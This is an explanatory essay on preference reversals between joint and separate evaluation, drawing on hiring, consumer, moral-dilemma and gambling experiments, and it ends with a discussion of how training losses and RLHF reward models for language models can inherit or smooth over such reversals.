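Ann always offers more to J and Beth always offers more to S, but the average offer is higher for J in joint evaluation and for S in separate evaluation.

Ann and Beth are still not fully consistent in this example, because each offers J $6,000 more when S is in view. With random assignment, a reliable difference in the averages means that the mode of evaluation changed at least some people's valuations, which violates procedure invariance for prices. But it doesn't show that any one person would rank the options differently in the two modes.

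We can learn more from majorities than from averages about how many people would reverse their ranking. In the neighbours' quarrel, 75% chose J and 71% rated S higher. If both figures describe the same population, at least 46% would do both, because at most 25% wouldn't pick J and at most 29% wouldn't rate S higher. The change from choosing to rating may be part of the cause here.

Researchers have observed the related reversals directly in individuals. The same people chose between the gambles and priced them, and individual participants made the circular choices among sound systems. But the gambling experiments changed the evaluation scale, and the sound systems were always presented in pairs.

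Testing one person in both modes is awkward because she may remember the first test during the second. An experimenter could spread the judgments over a couple of weeks, as Lemli and Landy did with their evaluation scales. Hiding the two options among dozens of others might also work, although she could then make some of the comparisons that separate evaluation is meant to exclude.

The charge of irrationality is best supported for dominated options and real money, and poorly supported for unfamiliar attributes. In both cases, it remains unclear which ranking people should act on. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) distinguishes internal inconsistency, where a decision changes with something that shouldn't matter, from substantive inconsistency, where a decision isn't the best one for the person who makes it. A reversal alone shows only internal inconsistency. To find out whether one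 ranking is substantively worse, researchers need an outside standard, such as money earned or pleasure felt.

### Employers who compare candidates

Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, used money as the standard. (The figures here come from the working paper; *Management Science* published the article in 2016.) They paid 180 people, half of them women, to do two rounds of either a math task, adding up sets of five two-digit numbers, or a verbal task, finding words in a grid of letters. Another 554 participants, all American college students, acted as employers. Each employer was told a worker's gender, first-round score and a few background facts that were the same for every worker, along with the average score, which was 10. The employer could hire that worker or take one at random from the pool, and earned $1 for every correct answer the hired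 worker gave in the second round.

In separate evaluation employers saw one worker, who had scored either 10 or 9. In joint evaluation they saw a man and a woman, one with each score. A worker's first score predicted the second well, and gender did not predict it reliably, so an employer who wanted to earn the most should have ignored gender. For the mathematical task, the figures for two of the workers show a full reversal:

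| | Hired when seen alone | Hired when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Worker J: a woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |
| Worker S: a man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |

Across both tasks, 66% of employers in separate evaluation hired the worker favoured by the stereotype, a man for mathematics or a woman for the verbal task. In joint evaluation, 32% hired the favoured worker and 31% hired the other. The remaining employers took a worker at random. Among employers who could choose a below-average worker, about 51% did so in separate evaluation and 8% in joint evaluation.

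These percentages overstate the change a little, because employers had two alternatives in separate evaluation and three in joint. Someone who chose at random would hire a given worker half the time in separate evaluation and a third of the time in joint. The effect on gender is also less certain than the effect on performance. When Bohnet and colleagues tested both changes in a single regression, the increase in the influence of performance was still statistically significant, but the decrease in the influence of gender was not. The two workers in a pair never had equal scores, so the experiment can't show whether employers would use gender stereotypes to choose between equal performers.

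The employers' beliefs seem to have been the problem. In a smaller experiment, 110 employers saw the score that their pay depended on, and they hired the worker favoured by the stereotype about as often (46%) as the other (43%). Bohnet and colleagues therefore suggest that joint evaluation may work partly by giving employers more evidence, which fits Sher and McKenzie's account.

Their model of this is simple. Suppose the employer believes that men score h points above the average of 10 on the mathematical task and women h points below it. Let τ² measure how unsure she is about h, and σ² how much a single score varies by luck. After seeing some scores, her new estimate of h is:

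- σ²h / (σ² + τ²) if she sees only the woman who scored 10
- (σ²h − τ²) / (σ² + τ²) if she sees only the man who scored 9
- (σ²h − τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) if she sees both

With h = 0.5 and both variances equal to 1, the estimates are 0.25, −0.25 and −0.17. An employer who sees only the woman still thinks women are worse than average, so she rejects the woman and takes a random worker. After seeing both candidates, she thinks women are slightly better than average and hires the woman.

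However, the model doesn't explain why 65% of employers hired the man who scored 9 in separate evaluation. Whenever the two scores together make the estimate negative, his score alone does too, because the numerator is the same. An employer who would hire the woman in joint evaluation should therefore reject the man in separate evaluation. Some employers may have disliked the uncertainty of a random worker, since those who were more tolerant of risk chose the random worker more often. Or perhaps, as Bohnet and colleagues also suggest, people rely on quick impressions when they see one candidate and think harder when they see two. Whatever the explanation, these employers earned more in joint evaluation.

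### Living with one option

Hsee and Zhang argue that comparison can make people choose worse, because people usually compare options when they choose but experience only the one they chose. They tell the story of a man who was shopping for expensive loudspeakers:

- Loudspeakers J sounded slightly better but were ugly and clashed with his furniture.
- Loudspeakers S sounded slightly worse but were attractive and matched it.

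A salesman encouraged him to compare the sound in a soundproof room, where he could hear the difference, and he bought J. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, but he could see the speakers every day. They annoyed him so much that he put them in the basement.

Hsee and Zhang call the error *distinction bias*. People comparing options tend to overestimate how much a difference between them will matter once they have only one. Hsee and Zhang expect this bias for differences of degree, such as a salary of $70,000 instead of $60,000, but not for differences of kind, such as an interesting job instead of a tedious one. A step-shaped evaluation function implies the same pattern.

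In their first experiment, 249 students imagined that they were selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group compared four levels of sales and predicted their happiness at each. Each of the other groups imagined one level. The scale ran from 1 to 9:

| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the other levels | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| Considered alone | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

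People who compared the sales levels rated 240 copies more than five points above 80. Among people who considered only one level, the difference was less than one point and not statistically reliable. They cared mostly about whether anyone had bought the book. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade, which students can judge easily, the two groups gave nearly the same answers.

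Part of this pattern could come from how people use rating scales. Someone who rates four levels of sales on one page may spread out the answers to show that 240 is more than 160, without expecting to feel five points happier. The remaining experiments are harder to dismiss. In one, students read lists of words and reported their mood. Those who read 25 positive words were no happier than those who read 10 (6.27 against 6.69), although people who compared the tasks expected the longer list to make them happier (6.73 against 6.03).

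The most elaborate experiment used chocolate, with 243 students at a Chinese university:

- Option J: write about a failure in one's life while eating a 15-gram chocolate
- Option S: write about a success in one's life while eating a 5-gram chocolate

Some students compared S and J and chose one for themselves, and others chose for strangers who would never know about the alternative. In both groups, 65% chose J. Students who received one option without a choice reported an average happiness of 2.41 with S and −0.71 with J, on a scale from −4 to 4. The choosers had predicted that strangers would enjoy the larger chocolate much more than the smaller one (2.67 against 0.47), but the strangers enjoyed the two about equally (1.65 against 1.94).

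To check whether people had chosen J despite knowing that S would be more pleasant, Hsee and Zhang asked another 33 students which option would make people happier, and 66% wrongly said J. Students who chose J for themselves also seem to have chosen badly, since they were less happy (0.09) than those who chose S (2.61). This is weaker evidence, because no student experienced both options and those who chose S may have been happier to begin with.

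Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in 2021 (*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*) and reproduced the result for the poems. But FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed (*Distinction Bias*). The general idea has support, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact sizes of these gaps.

Hsee and Zhang advise people to evaluate options in the same mode in which they will experience their choice. The salesman could have put the two pairs of speakers in separate rooms, asked the customer for an overall impression of the first, and given him a break before showing him the second. But Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2012), in *Eternal Quest for the Best*, found that people who saw their options one at a time were less satisfied with their choice, and less committed to it, than people who saw them all at once.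 The customer would also see the speakers one at a time, so this method might help him pick the right pair and still leave him less content with it.

### Choosing a mode for a purpose

Sunstein concludes that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable in general. Joint evaluation provides more information, but he argues that people who compare options may give too much weight to features that hardly affect anyone's experience, like the sound of the loudspeakers.

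Comparing options may also distort how people judge them. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, raises this as a difficulty for the philosophical view that rational preferences rest on comparing the options. If contrast with a neighbouring option can make something look better or worse than it is, a ranking isn't correct just because it came from a comparison.

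In Sunstein's legal cases, jurors who saw the burned child and the defrauded bank together raised the child's award above the bank's, and most people would call that an improvement. But two cases are a very small sample. If the jurors had seen the child's case beside a factory explosion that killed a dozen workers, they might have lowered the award, so a lawyer who could pick the second case would have a good deal of control over the result. Similarly, in his other example, protecting dolphins ranks below a human health cause, but it might rank high beside a new opera house.

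McKenzie and colleagues reach a similar position from their account of inference. They think the better mode depends on how closely the options on display resemble the options that exist. Joint evaluation is presumably better when the displayed options are representative and may be worse when they aren't. Another approach is to supply the missing facts. An admissions officer who sees one applicant's score on an unfamiliar test needs the average score more than a second applicant to compare.

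Hsee and Zhang's examples suggest that the purpose of a judgment matters as much as the information available. A college that wants the students with the most academic potential should compare applicants, because it wants the higher potential even if the difference would be hard to notice in one applicant judged alone. A woman buying a dress for a party should compare dresses, because the guests will compare hers with others. The man buying loudspeakers should not compare, because he will listen to only one pair at home. By the same reasoning, the employers in Bohnet's study were right to compare workers, since their pay depended on a score and not on their impression of the worker.

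The neighbours are a harder case. If the homeowner accepts $600, she has $100 more than the equal split would give her, but she still lives near the neighbour who got $800. Whether she should trust the ranking she makes when comparing the two settlements depends on whether she will keep thinking about the $800.

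## Why the inconsistency persists

A person who acts on both rankings may end up with the goods she started with and less money. A series of trades that does this is called a money pump, provided she finds each trade acceptable when it comes. Hsee's CD changers show how one would work. Students who did not know the usual range of distortion ratings would pay an average of $212 for J and $256 for S when they saw one machine, and $228 for J and $204 for S when they saw both. Suppose that one person holds all four of these values and already owns J. A trader offers her three trades:

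| What she sees | What she does | Her balance |
|---|---|---|
| J alone | Sells J for $212 | +$212 |
| S alone | Buys S for $256 | −$44 |
| Both machines | Hands over S and $24 in return for J | −$68 |

She owns J again and is $68 poorer. At these exact prices she would be indifferent to each trade, but if the trader improved every offer by a dollar, each trade would seem to her like a gain and she would still lose $65.

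The $68 is J's lead in joint evaluation ($24) plus S's lead in separate evaluation ($44). Hsee's statistic tests this same quantity, the change in the gap between the options when the mode changes. A trader therefore doesn't need a complete reversal to profit from her. If she valued J at $10 more than S in separate evaluation and $24 more in joint evaluation, she would gain $10 on the first two trades and pay $24 on the third, for a loss of $14.

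The trader can also profit from people who never change their minds about which machine is better. Ann and Beth, the invented employers in the previous section, never change which candidate they prefer, but each values J more, relative to S, when she sees both. Each would therefore lose money if job candidates were goods that she could trade. By the same arithmetic, a trader who knew every student's own prices could take an average of $68 per student, whether or not any one student's preference reversed.

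### What the trader needs

The loss depends on several circumstances that Hsee's experiment didn't create. The same person has to hold both sets of values, but each student priced the machines in only one condition. A student who had just offered $256 for S might be reluctant to value it at only $204 a minute later.

Her buying and selling prices also have to match. Hsee asked students what they would pay, but the first trade depends on what an owner would accept. People usually ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, and this second inconsistency can protect her from the trader. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a long series of experiments and surveys, beginning in 1984, that found a much larger gap than standard economic theory can explain. If she wanted $280 for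 J instead of $212, about a third more, the trader would make nothing. If she also became attached to S, he would have to charge less for the swap.

The trader also needs her to forget that the machine she has just sold had 0.003% distortion. If she remembers that figure when he shows her S, S's 0.01% looks poor and she won't pay $256. By the end of the third trade she has seen both machines together, and she would have to forget that too before he could start again.

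How often the trick works on the same person depends on why her values change. In Sher and McKenzie's account, people learn about what is normal from a second option. She then loses the $68 because she lacked that information, and she should not lose it again once she has it. But if people simply give more weight to sound quality whenever they see two machines together, whatever they already know, she could go on losing $68 a round. An experiment that ran the three trades twice on the same people could help to tell these accounts apart.

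Finally, the trader has to control what she sees. If J were on the shelf when he offered her S, she would compare the two. He would also have to hide the range of distortion ratings from her, because at the average prices of the students who knew the range, the same three trades would leave her $9 richer.

### Why the loss is rare

These conditions seldom occur together, which may explain why reversals persist. People may keep two conflicting rankings because they rarely use both at once, so nothing prompts them to reconcile the two. This hypothesis fits much of ordinary life, but the evidence for it is mixed.

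Joint and separate evaluation often happen at different times. A household might compare CD changers in one afternoon and then use the one it bought for years. In organisations, different people may do the two kinds of evaluation. A manager who screens applications as they arrive may reject a programmer whom a committee would have hired after comparing all the applicants. If the committee never sees her application, nobody holds conflicting opinions of her or finds out that the company's procedure is inconsistent.

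People also tend to use goods without the alternatives beside them. Someone who has paid too much for S plays her CDs on it without J to compare, so she cannot hear what she gave up. Loomes and colleagues' market discipline hypothesis is that people in repeated markets correct the errors that cost them money. A buyer makes such an error only if she buys at a price above what the good is worth to her or fails to buy at a price below it. The market does not penalize her other errors.

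Suppose that S is worth $204 to the person who would pay $256 for it. (This assumes that her joint ranking is the right one, which is often debatable.) If the shop charges $190, her error costs her nothing, because she would have bought the machine anyway. If it charges $270, she doesn't buy and also loses nothing. Only a price between $204 and $256 hurts her. If she pays $230, she overpays by $26 but believes that she got a $256 machine at a discount. Because she doesn't notice the loss, the market can't correct it.

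Sellers can profit from this inconsistency without leading customers through a loop of trades. Hsee advises manufacturers to compare a product with its rival in an advertisement only if the product is better on the hard-to-evaluate attribute, and he gives job applicants the same advice. Suppose that both CD changers cost $220. Going by the average prices people were willing to pay, a customer who sees only one machine would buy it if it is S (which she values at $256) but not if it is J ($212). A customer who sees both would consider J worth the price ($228) but not S ($204). The seller can therefore determine which machine she buys by choosing whether to display them together. She buys only once, pays less than she was willing to, and may never learn that she would have bought the other machine under a different display.

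If S's maker does well by advertising alone, J's maker has a reason to put the two machines side by side, so competition should sometimes lead people to judge them jointly. But comparison raises what people would pay for J by $16 and lowers what they would pay for S by $52, so S's maker has more to gain by preventing it than J's maker has by arranging it.

### One option after another

If reversals persist because people seldom judge the same options both jointly and separately, they should weaken when people judge the options within a few minutes of each other.

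The evidence suggests that remembering a recently seen option affects judgments less than one might expect. Most participants in the neighbour study rated S higher even though they had probably judged J as well. People who saw Lemli and Landy's cancer programmes in sequence never came to favour J, whereas those who saw them in pairs did. Lemli and Landy also describe Erlandsson's research on dilemmas about which group of people to help. Participants who saw the programmes in sequence rated them about the same, however many people each would help, but in joint evaluation the ratings depended largely on the number of lives saved. Those who saw the programmes in sequence had presumably seen the other numbers only moments before, but didn't use them much.

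Lemli and Landy's experiment shows that judging programmes in sequence is a poor substitute for comparing them side by side. But because no group judged only one programme, we can't tell whether the sequence reduced the reversal.

### Two emergencies at once

People may respond more strongly to an earlier judgment when it was a moral one. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) studied this in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* using the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one person to save them. Most people would flip a switch to divert the vehicle onto a side track, where it kills one person, but would not push or drop someone into its path, although this also kills one person to save the others.

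Barak-Corren and colleagues recruited 300 people online, paid them 15 cents each, and asked them what they would do about a runaway boxcar:

- Option J: flip a switch that drops a large man through a trap door onto the track, where his body stops the boxcar. He dies and five workers live.
- Option S: flip a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one worker. Three other workers live.

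Some participants read about only one of these emergencies. Others read that both were happening at the same time, on two tracks, and that they could reach only one of the switches.

| | Drop the man (J) | Divert the boxcar (S) | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| J alone | 41% | not offered | 59% |
| S alone | not offered | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Both at once | 45% | 18.1% | 37.2% |

Barak-Corren and colleagues chose the numbers so that each answer fits one moral principle. Someone who wants to save the most lives will drop the man. Someone who thinks it is wrong to do harm, whatever the result, will do nothing. Diverting is the best answer only for someone who thinks it is worse to use a person's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. The researchers call this the intention principle and conclude that people largely abandon it when they consider both cases.

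Part of the change involves no inconsistency, however. Someone who would act in either emergency will choose J if she can reach only one switch, because J saves five people instead of three. She therefore counts towards S when she reads about S alone, and towards J when she reads about both. The separate answers imply that at least 34.5% of people would divert the boxcar but would not drop the man (75.5% minus 41%). Even if all of them had chosen S when they read about both, J could still have beaten S by 41% to 34.5% without anyone changing her mind.

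But only 18.1% of the people who saw both emergencies diverted the boxcar, so about half of those who drew the distinction seem to have given it up. With roughly 100 people in each group, this shortfall is only a little larger than chance would readily explain. Most of the shift was towards doing nothing, which rose from 24.5% among people who read about S alone to 37.2% among those who read about both. That difference just misses significance at the 5% level. The share who chose to drop the man rose by only 4 points.

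Earlier research may explain why the distinction is so fragile. In a 2006 study by Cushman and others, most people who judged the two kinds of case differently couldn't justify doing so, and only a small minority clearly appealed to the intention principle. People who have to treat two cases differently in one answer may look for a reason they can state, and "save the most people" and "do no harm" are easier to state than a rule about means and side effects. When Barak-Corren and colleagues later required people to choose between the two harmful actions, people preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more aversive.

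When people faced both cases at once, fewer of them gave the mixed pattern of answers. Some moved towards doing nothing and a few towards dropping the man. It is unclear whether they were correcting a mistake. Someone who accepts the intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, can give the mixed answers without being inconsistent. People who gave up the principle under pressure may have lost a distinction they had good reason to make.

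Order also matters more here than it did for the medical programmes. Barak-Corren and colleagues cite three studies in which people judged pushing someone in front of the trolley before they judged diverting it. After judging the push, people considered diverting less permissible. Someone who has condemned the push may feel bound to take the same position on the next case, whereas reading a survival rate doesn't commit her to any position. If this is right, the person who chooses the order of the cases has some control over which principle people will apply, just as a seller has some control over which machine a customer will prefer.

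### Taking money from people who reverse

Economists have built working money pumps in the laboratory, and these experiments test whether people become consistent when inconsistency costs them money. They concern a different reversal, between choosing and pricing gambles, where the type of answer changes as well as the evaluation mode. They therefore can't show directly what would happen with the CD changers.

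Suppose someone would rather play a bet she will probably win than a long shot, but prices the likely bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. An experimenter sells her the long shot for $5, lets her exchange it for the likely bet, and buys the likely bet from her for $3. She now has no bets and is $2 poorer. *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) was an early paper connecting the reversal with arbitrage, the practice of profiting from inconsistent prices.

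Loomes and colleagues review a 1990 experiment in which Chu and Chu forced participants whose choices and prices conflicted to go through a losing cycle of this kind. Participants who repeated the same tasks and lost money each time they reversed soon learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also did better on new pairs of bets, where they could not have relied on memorised answers.

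According to Loomes and colleagues, *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001) found that the lesson people learned from losing money on reversals carried over to hypothetical bets, where a reversal cost nothing, and to bets whose prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found similar effects when they explained money pumps with hypothetical examples instead of taking people's money.

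It is less clear what people learned. In the study with the grizzly bears, people mainly put lower prices on long shots. Cherry and Shogren found that people then priced low-probability lotteries lower even when there was no second bet to be consistent with. So the participants may have learned that long shots are worth less than they seem, rather than to check their prices against their choices. That rule is sensible and happens to remove most reversals of this kind, but it would not help someone who has to price a CD changer and has no idea whether 0.01% distortion is good. None of these experiments tested whether the lesson carried over to reversals between joint and separate evaluation.

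Loomes and colleagues doubt that the lesson applies much to ordinary markets. In the laboratory, a person loses money within minutes of giving an inconsistent answer and can easily see why. Elsewhere, they argue, people meet such obvious money pumps mostly in confidence tricks, and avoid them through simple habits, such as ignoring offers from strangers at the door. Professional traders do profit from inconsistent prices, but they affect ordinary consumers only indirectly, through the prices those consumers see.

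### Markets where nobody sets the trap

Loomes and colleagues ran markets without a money pump to find out what people learn from ordinary trading. They divided 175 students at the University of East Anglia into groups of five or seven. The long shot offered a 19% chance of winning £18, and the likely bet an 81% chance of winning £4. The students bought and sold each bet in separate auctions of six rounds each. The middle bid or asking price in the group set the market price. After each round, the students learned this price and whether they had traded. After all the auctions, they chose between the two bets. Finally, the experimenters picked one round or the choice at random and carried it out for real money.

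The table shows how many students gave conflicting answers, using their prices from the first and last rounds:

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likely bet, asked more for the long shot | 49 | 42 |
| Chose the long shot, asked more for the likely bet | 10 | 19 |
| Chose the likely bet, bid more for the long shot | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the long shot, bid more for the likely bet | 10 | 12 |

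Experience did not make students more consistent. Total reversals went from 59 to 61 with selling prices and from 49 to 53 with buying prices. The usual pattern, in which people choose the likely bet but put a higher price on the long shot, became somewhat less dominant for selling prices because students asked less for the long shot as the rounds went on. Its dominance hardly changed for buying prices.

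Cox and Grether's 1996 result was more encouraging, with the usual pattern declining over repeated auctions. Loomes and colleagues suspect that the auction itself may have produced part of the decline. In Cox and Grether's selling auctions, the second-lowest asking price set the market price, so most students saw a price below their own. If people who are unsure of a bet's value drift towards the prices they see, their asking prices will fall. The long shot's price has further to fall, because an £18 prize allows a much wider range of plausible prices than a £4 prize. Reversals would then decline without anyone noticing an error. Setting the market price at the middle asking price removes this downward pull.

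The same auctions weakened the protection that owners get from asking high prices. In the first round, the students who set the market price asked significantly more for each bet than they would pay for it. By the last round, the difference was no longer significant for these students, though it was still significant across all students. If this holds for other goods, experienced traders may be easier to exploit than beginners in one respect, because they lose much of the gap between buying and selling prices but keep the conflicting rankings.

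These results fit the idea that reversals persist because people seldom compare the two judgments. The auctions gave the students plenty of feedback, but only about the market price. Each student made her choice once, at the end, and nothing prompted her to compare it with her prices. Chu and Chu's losing cycle exposed the conflict between participants' prices and choices, and the participants changed their answers.

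### When seeing both isn't enough

Other experiments with gambles count against the hypothesis. In López-Pérez and Spiegelman's experiment, 19% of the answers from the group that kept a written record were still reversals of the usual kind. Another group made choices and set prices for all three pairs of bets in random order, so people often priced a bet long after seeing its partner. If reversals came from forgetting the other bet, this group should have reversed most often, but the groups didn't rank as predicted. López-Pérez and Spiegelman also describe an eye-tracking study in which people who looked more at the other bet put a lower price on the long shot, as one would expect if comparison matters. The prices didn't fall far enough to change how often people reversed.

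*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004) reports the opposite. In its two experiments, some people judged the bets separately and others in pairs, and within each mode some chose while others named selling prices. Those who judged the bets separately favoured the riskier ones and those who judged them in pairs favoured the safer ones, whether they chose or priced. On this evidence, the gambling reversal disappears when the evaluation mode stays the same, and it resembles the joint-separate reversal much more than López-Pérez and Spiegelman's results imply.

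The difference may lie in how people saw the other bet. Someone pricing a single bet has no particular reason to look at a drawing of the other one, even if it is on a sheet of paper within view, but someone who has to judge both bets together can hardly avoid comparing them. That would also explain why people who see medical programmes one after another make so little use of the earlier numbers. If so, people can judge bets separately and jointly within a short time, and even at the same desk, without connecting the two judgments.

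Reversals may also persist because people see no sign that their answers have consequences. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* attributes part of the gambling reversal to the bets being hypothetical. When people only imagined the bets, the gap between their choices and prices was too systematic for random error to explain. When the experimenters played the bets out, even without paying anyone, the answers were consistent with stable preferences and some careless mistakes, apparently because people could keep score. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed earlier experiments and found that payments which reward honest answers also bring choices and prices closer together overall. However, Loomes and colleagues' students could win real money and still reversed their preferences.

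Someone who places a bet learns whether it paid, but someone who buys a CD changer would need a second machine in the same room to learn what she had missed. Card dealers do get feedback, since they see many cards and learn what each one sells for. List still found the less-is-better effect among them, though it was weaker than among collectors. Loomes and colleagues cite his result as evidence that some inconsistencies may survive market experience.

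## What follows for models trained on separate prompts

People may keep two conflicting rankings because they seldom use both at once. Training keeps the two judgments even more separate in large language models. One training prompt may ask the model to score a single answer, and another may ask which of two answers is better. The model usually handles each prompt without seeing the others.

### How a training loss adds up

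Each training prompt comes with a target, such as the score that a person gave. A loss function measures how far the model's response is from the target, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its responses) to make the average loss smaller:

L = (1/N) × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the losses on the first and second prompts, and N is the number of prompts. Each term depends on only one prompt and its target. If a model scores S above J in one prompt and chooses J over S in another, no term measures the conflict.

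In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) trained models to score answers using two losses of this kind. One averages the squared error over single answers that someone has rated, and the other averages an error over pairs that someone has ranked. Each term in the second loss compares only the two answers in one pair. Neither loss has a term that compares an answer's rating with the choices people made about it.

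If people's judgments contain a reversal, a loss of this form does not penalize a model for reproducing it. This is a deduction from the form of the loss, not an experimental finding. Suppose that people who see one option give J an average of 6 out of 10 and S an average of 7, but 75% of people who see both choose J. The loss on each score is the squared distance from the average, and the loss on a choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person picked. To minimize these losses, a model has to match all three figures.

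A model is consistent in this example if its choices follow from its scores. The rule is that it chooses J with probability σ(score of J − score of S), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The table shows how much each model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss:

| Model | Score for J | Score for S | Chooses J | Extra loss on scores | Extra loss on choices |
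|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches everything | 6 | 7 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Consistent, keeps the scores | 6 | 7 | 27% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Consistent, keeps the choices | 7.05 | 5.95 | 75% | 2.20 | 0 |
| Best consistent compromise | 6.2 | 6.8 | 35% | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The model that reproduces the reversal has the lowest loss. The best consistent model has an extra loss of 0.41, and it nearly matches the scores but gets the choice wrong. The sizes of these differences depend on how heavily training weighs the two kinds of error, but the model that reproduces the reversal still ranks first as long as both kinds have some weight. A much looser rule, which only forbids a model to score S higher and choose J more than half the time, adds at least 0.13 to the loss. A model reaches that minimum by keeping the scores and choosing J exactly half the time.

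### When the targets agree, conflict or are missing

The example assumes that the targets conflict, but for most pairs of options they probably don't. If people had scored J 7 and S 6 and chosen J 73% of the time, one set of values would fit every prompt. The most accurate model would then be consistent even without a penalty for inconsistency.

Sometimes the data contain targets for only one way of judging. Suppose people had compared J and S but nobody had scored either one alone. The loss would be the same whether the model gave J a 2 or a 9, so the score would depend on how the model generalises from everything else it has learned, and might or might not be consistent with its comparison of J and S.

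Training can favour consistency if it adds a penalty for the conflict itself. In the invented example, the best consistent model has an extra loss of 0.41, so a fixed penalty for breaking the rule has to be larger than that. With a penalty of 0.3, a model that reverses would still have the lower loss. When one kind of target is missing, any penalty is enough, however small, because being consistent doesn't reduce accuracy.

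A penalty of this kind requires a calculation that includes both responses, or a person who sees both and objects. Asking more people to score J and S separately only makes the estimates of 6 and 7 more precise.

### From pairs of answers to one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to shape a chatbot's behaviour after its initial training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. Human raters rank possible answers. Developers combine the rankings when several people have judged the same answers. They use the results to train a reward model that can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

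Raters usually see two answers side by side, which is joint evaluation, for a good practical reason. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, raters who compared items in pairs agreed more closely on rankings than raters who scored items singly. The single scores varied with the person as well as the item. One rater's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of items given the lowest or highest score ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another.

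The reward model has to turn these comparisons into one number for each answer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in the letters used for the other examples is:

P(J preferred) = σ(r_J − r_S)

Here r_J and r_S are the scores of answers J and S. If 75% of raters prefer J, the best fit makes σ(r_J − r_S) equal to 0.75, so r_J − r_S = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. The comparison determines only the gap, so scores of 5.1 and 4 fit as well as 1.1 and 0.

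A reward model of this kind cannot reproduce a reversal, because it gives J the same score whatever stands beside it. It learns from judgments people made in joint evaluation but scores answers one at a time. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that the method assumes preferences don't depend on how developers collect them, so that judgments from different raters, framings and contexts are interchangeable. This assumption is called procedure invariance. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace it to the technique's origins. Reinforcement learning came partly from control problems, where a given action in a given situation always earns the same reward, but human preferences are less steady.

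### The answer that a user sees

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer. If the developers trained the chatbot on comparisons, it should tend to write answers like J. But the user judges that answer on its own, and might have liked one like S better.

For example, someone might ask whether she can take two medicines together. Answer J lists several exceptions and is tiring to read, while answer S is short and clear but leaves out an exception. A rater who sees both notices the omission and prefers J. A user who sees only S has no way of noticing it, and a user who sees only J may just notice that it is long. She would then be like the man who bought the better-sounding loudspeakers and disliked having them at home. But if the omitted exception applies to her, J is still the better answer, even if she dislikes reading it. The mismatch matters more for qualities that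 mainly affect the experience of reading, such as tone and length, than for accuracy.

Coyne doesn't discuss evaluation modes, but his distinction between three roles for raters helps in choosing one. Raters may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, give evidence about some fact, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. If they are giving evidence about whether an answer is true, they should presumably see any alternatives that would help them find errors. If they are representing the people who will use the system, there is a case for showing them only one answer, because that is what those people will see.

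A 2023 experiment by Bansal and colleagues bears on which ranking a trained model learns. They trained two reward models for the small language model Alpaca-7B, one on ratings of single answers and the other on rankings of pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, supplied both the ratings and the rankings. For each new question, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers written by Alpaca, and human judges compared the picks with a stronger model's answers. Alpaca won 33.9% of these comparisons without any selection, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on rankings.

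When the judges rated answers one at a time, the advantage of training on rankings disappeared. The gain over plain Alpaca was 4.3 points with rankings and 5 points with ratings, a difference too small to show that ratings did better. The result suggests that much of the gain from training on comparisons may show up only in comparisons. It doesn't show that users were worse off. The judges also ranked answers in one mode and rated them in the other, so the evaluation scale changed along with the evaluation mode, as it did for the quarrelling neighbours.

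Comparisons also measure only the gap between two answers to the same question, and leave open how either compares with an answer to another question. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, paired an answer that had won its original comparison with one that had lost a different comparison, and asked people and a language model which dealt better with its own question. The earlier winner failed to win 48% of the time, mostly because of ties. The better of two poor answers can reasonably lose to the worse of two good ones, so this isn't a reversal, but it shows that whether people prefer an answer also depends on its rival. They also trained a model on comparisons between questions, and it did better than one trained in the usual way by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogues, with a language model as the judge. Training can therefore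 include terms that link different questions. A similar term could link the score an answer gets on its own to the choices people make about it, though their method doesn't do this.

### Raters without a stable ranking

Asking which ranking a model inherits assumes that raters have two rankings, one for joint and one for separate evaluation, but some may have none. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the judgments developers collect are not genuine preferences but answers from people with no opinion, preferences formed on the spot, or errors that come from the task itself, such as careless reading.

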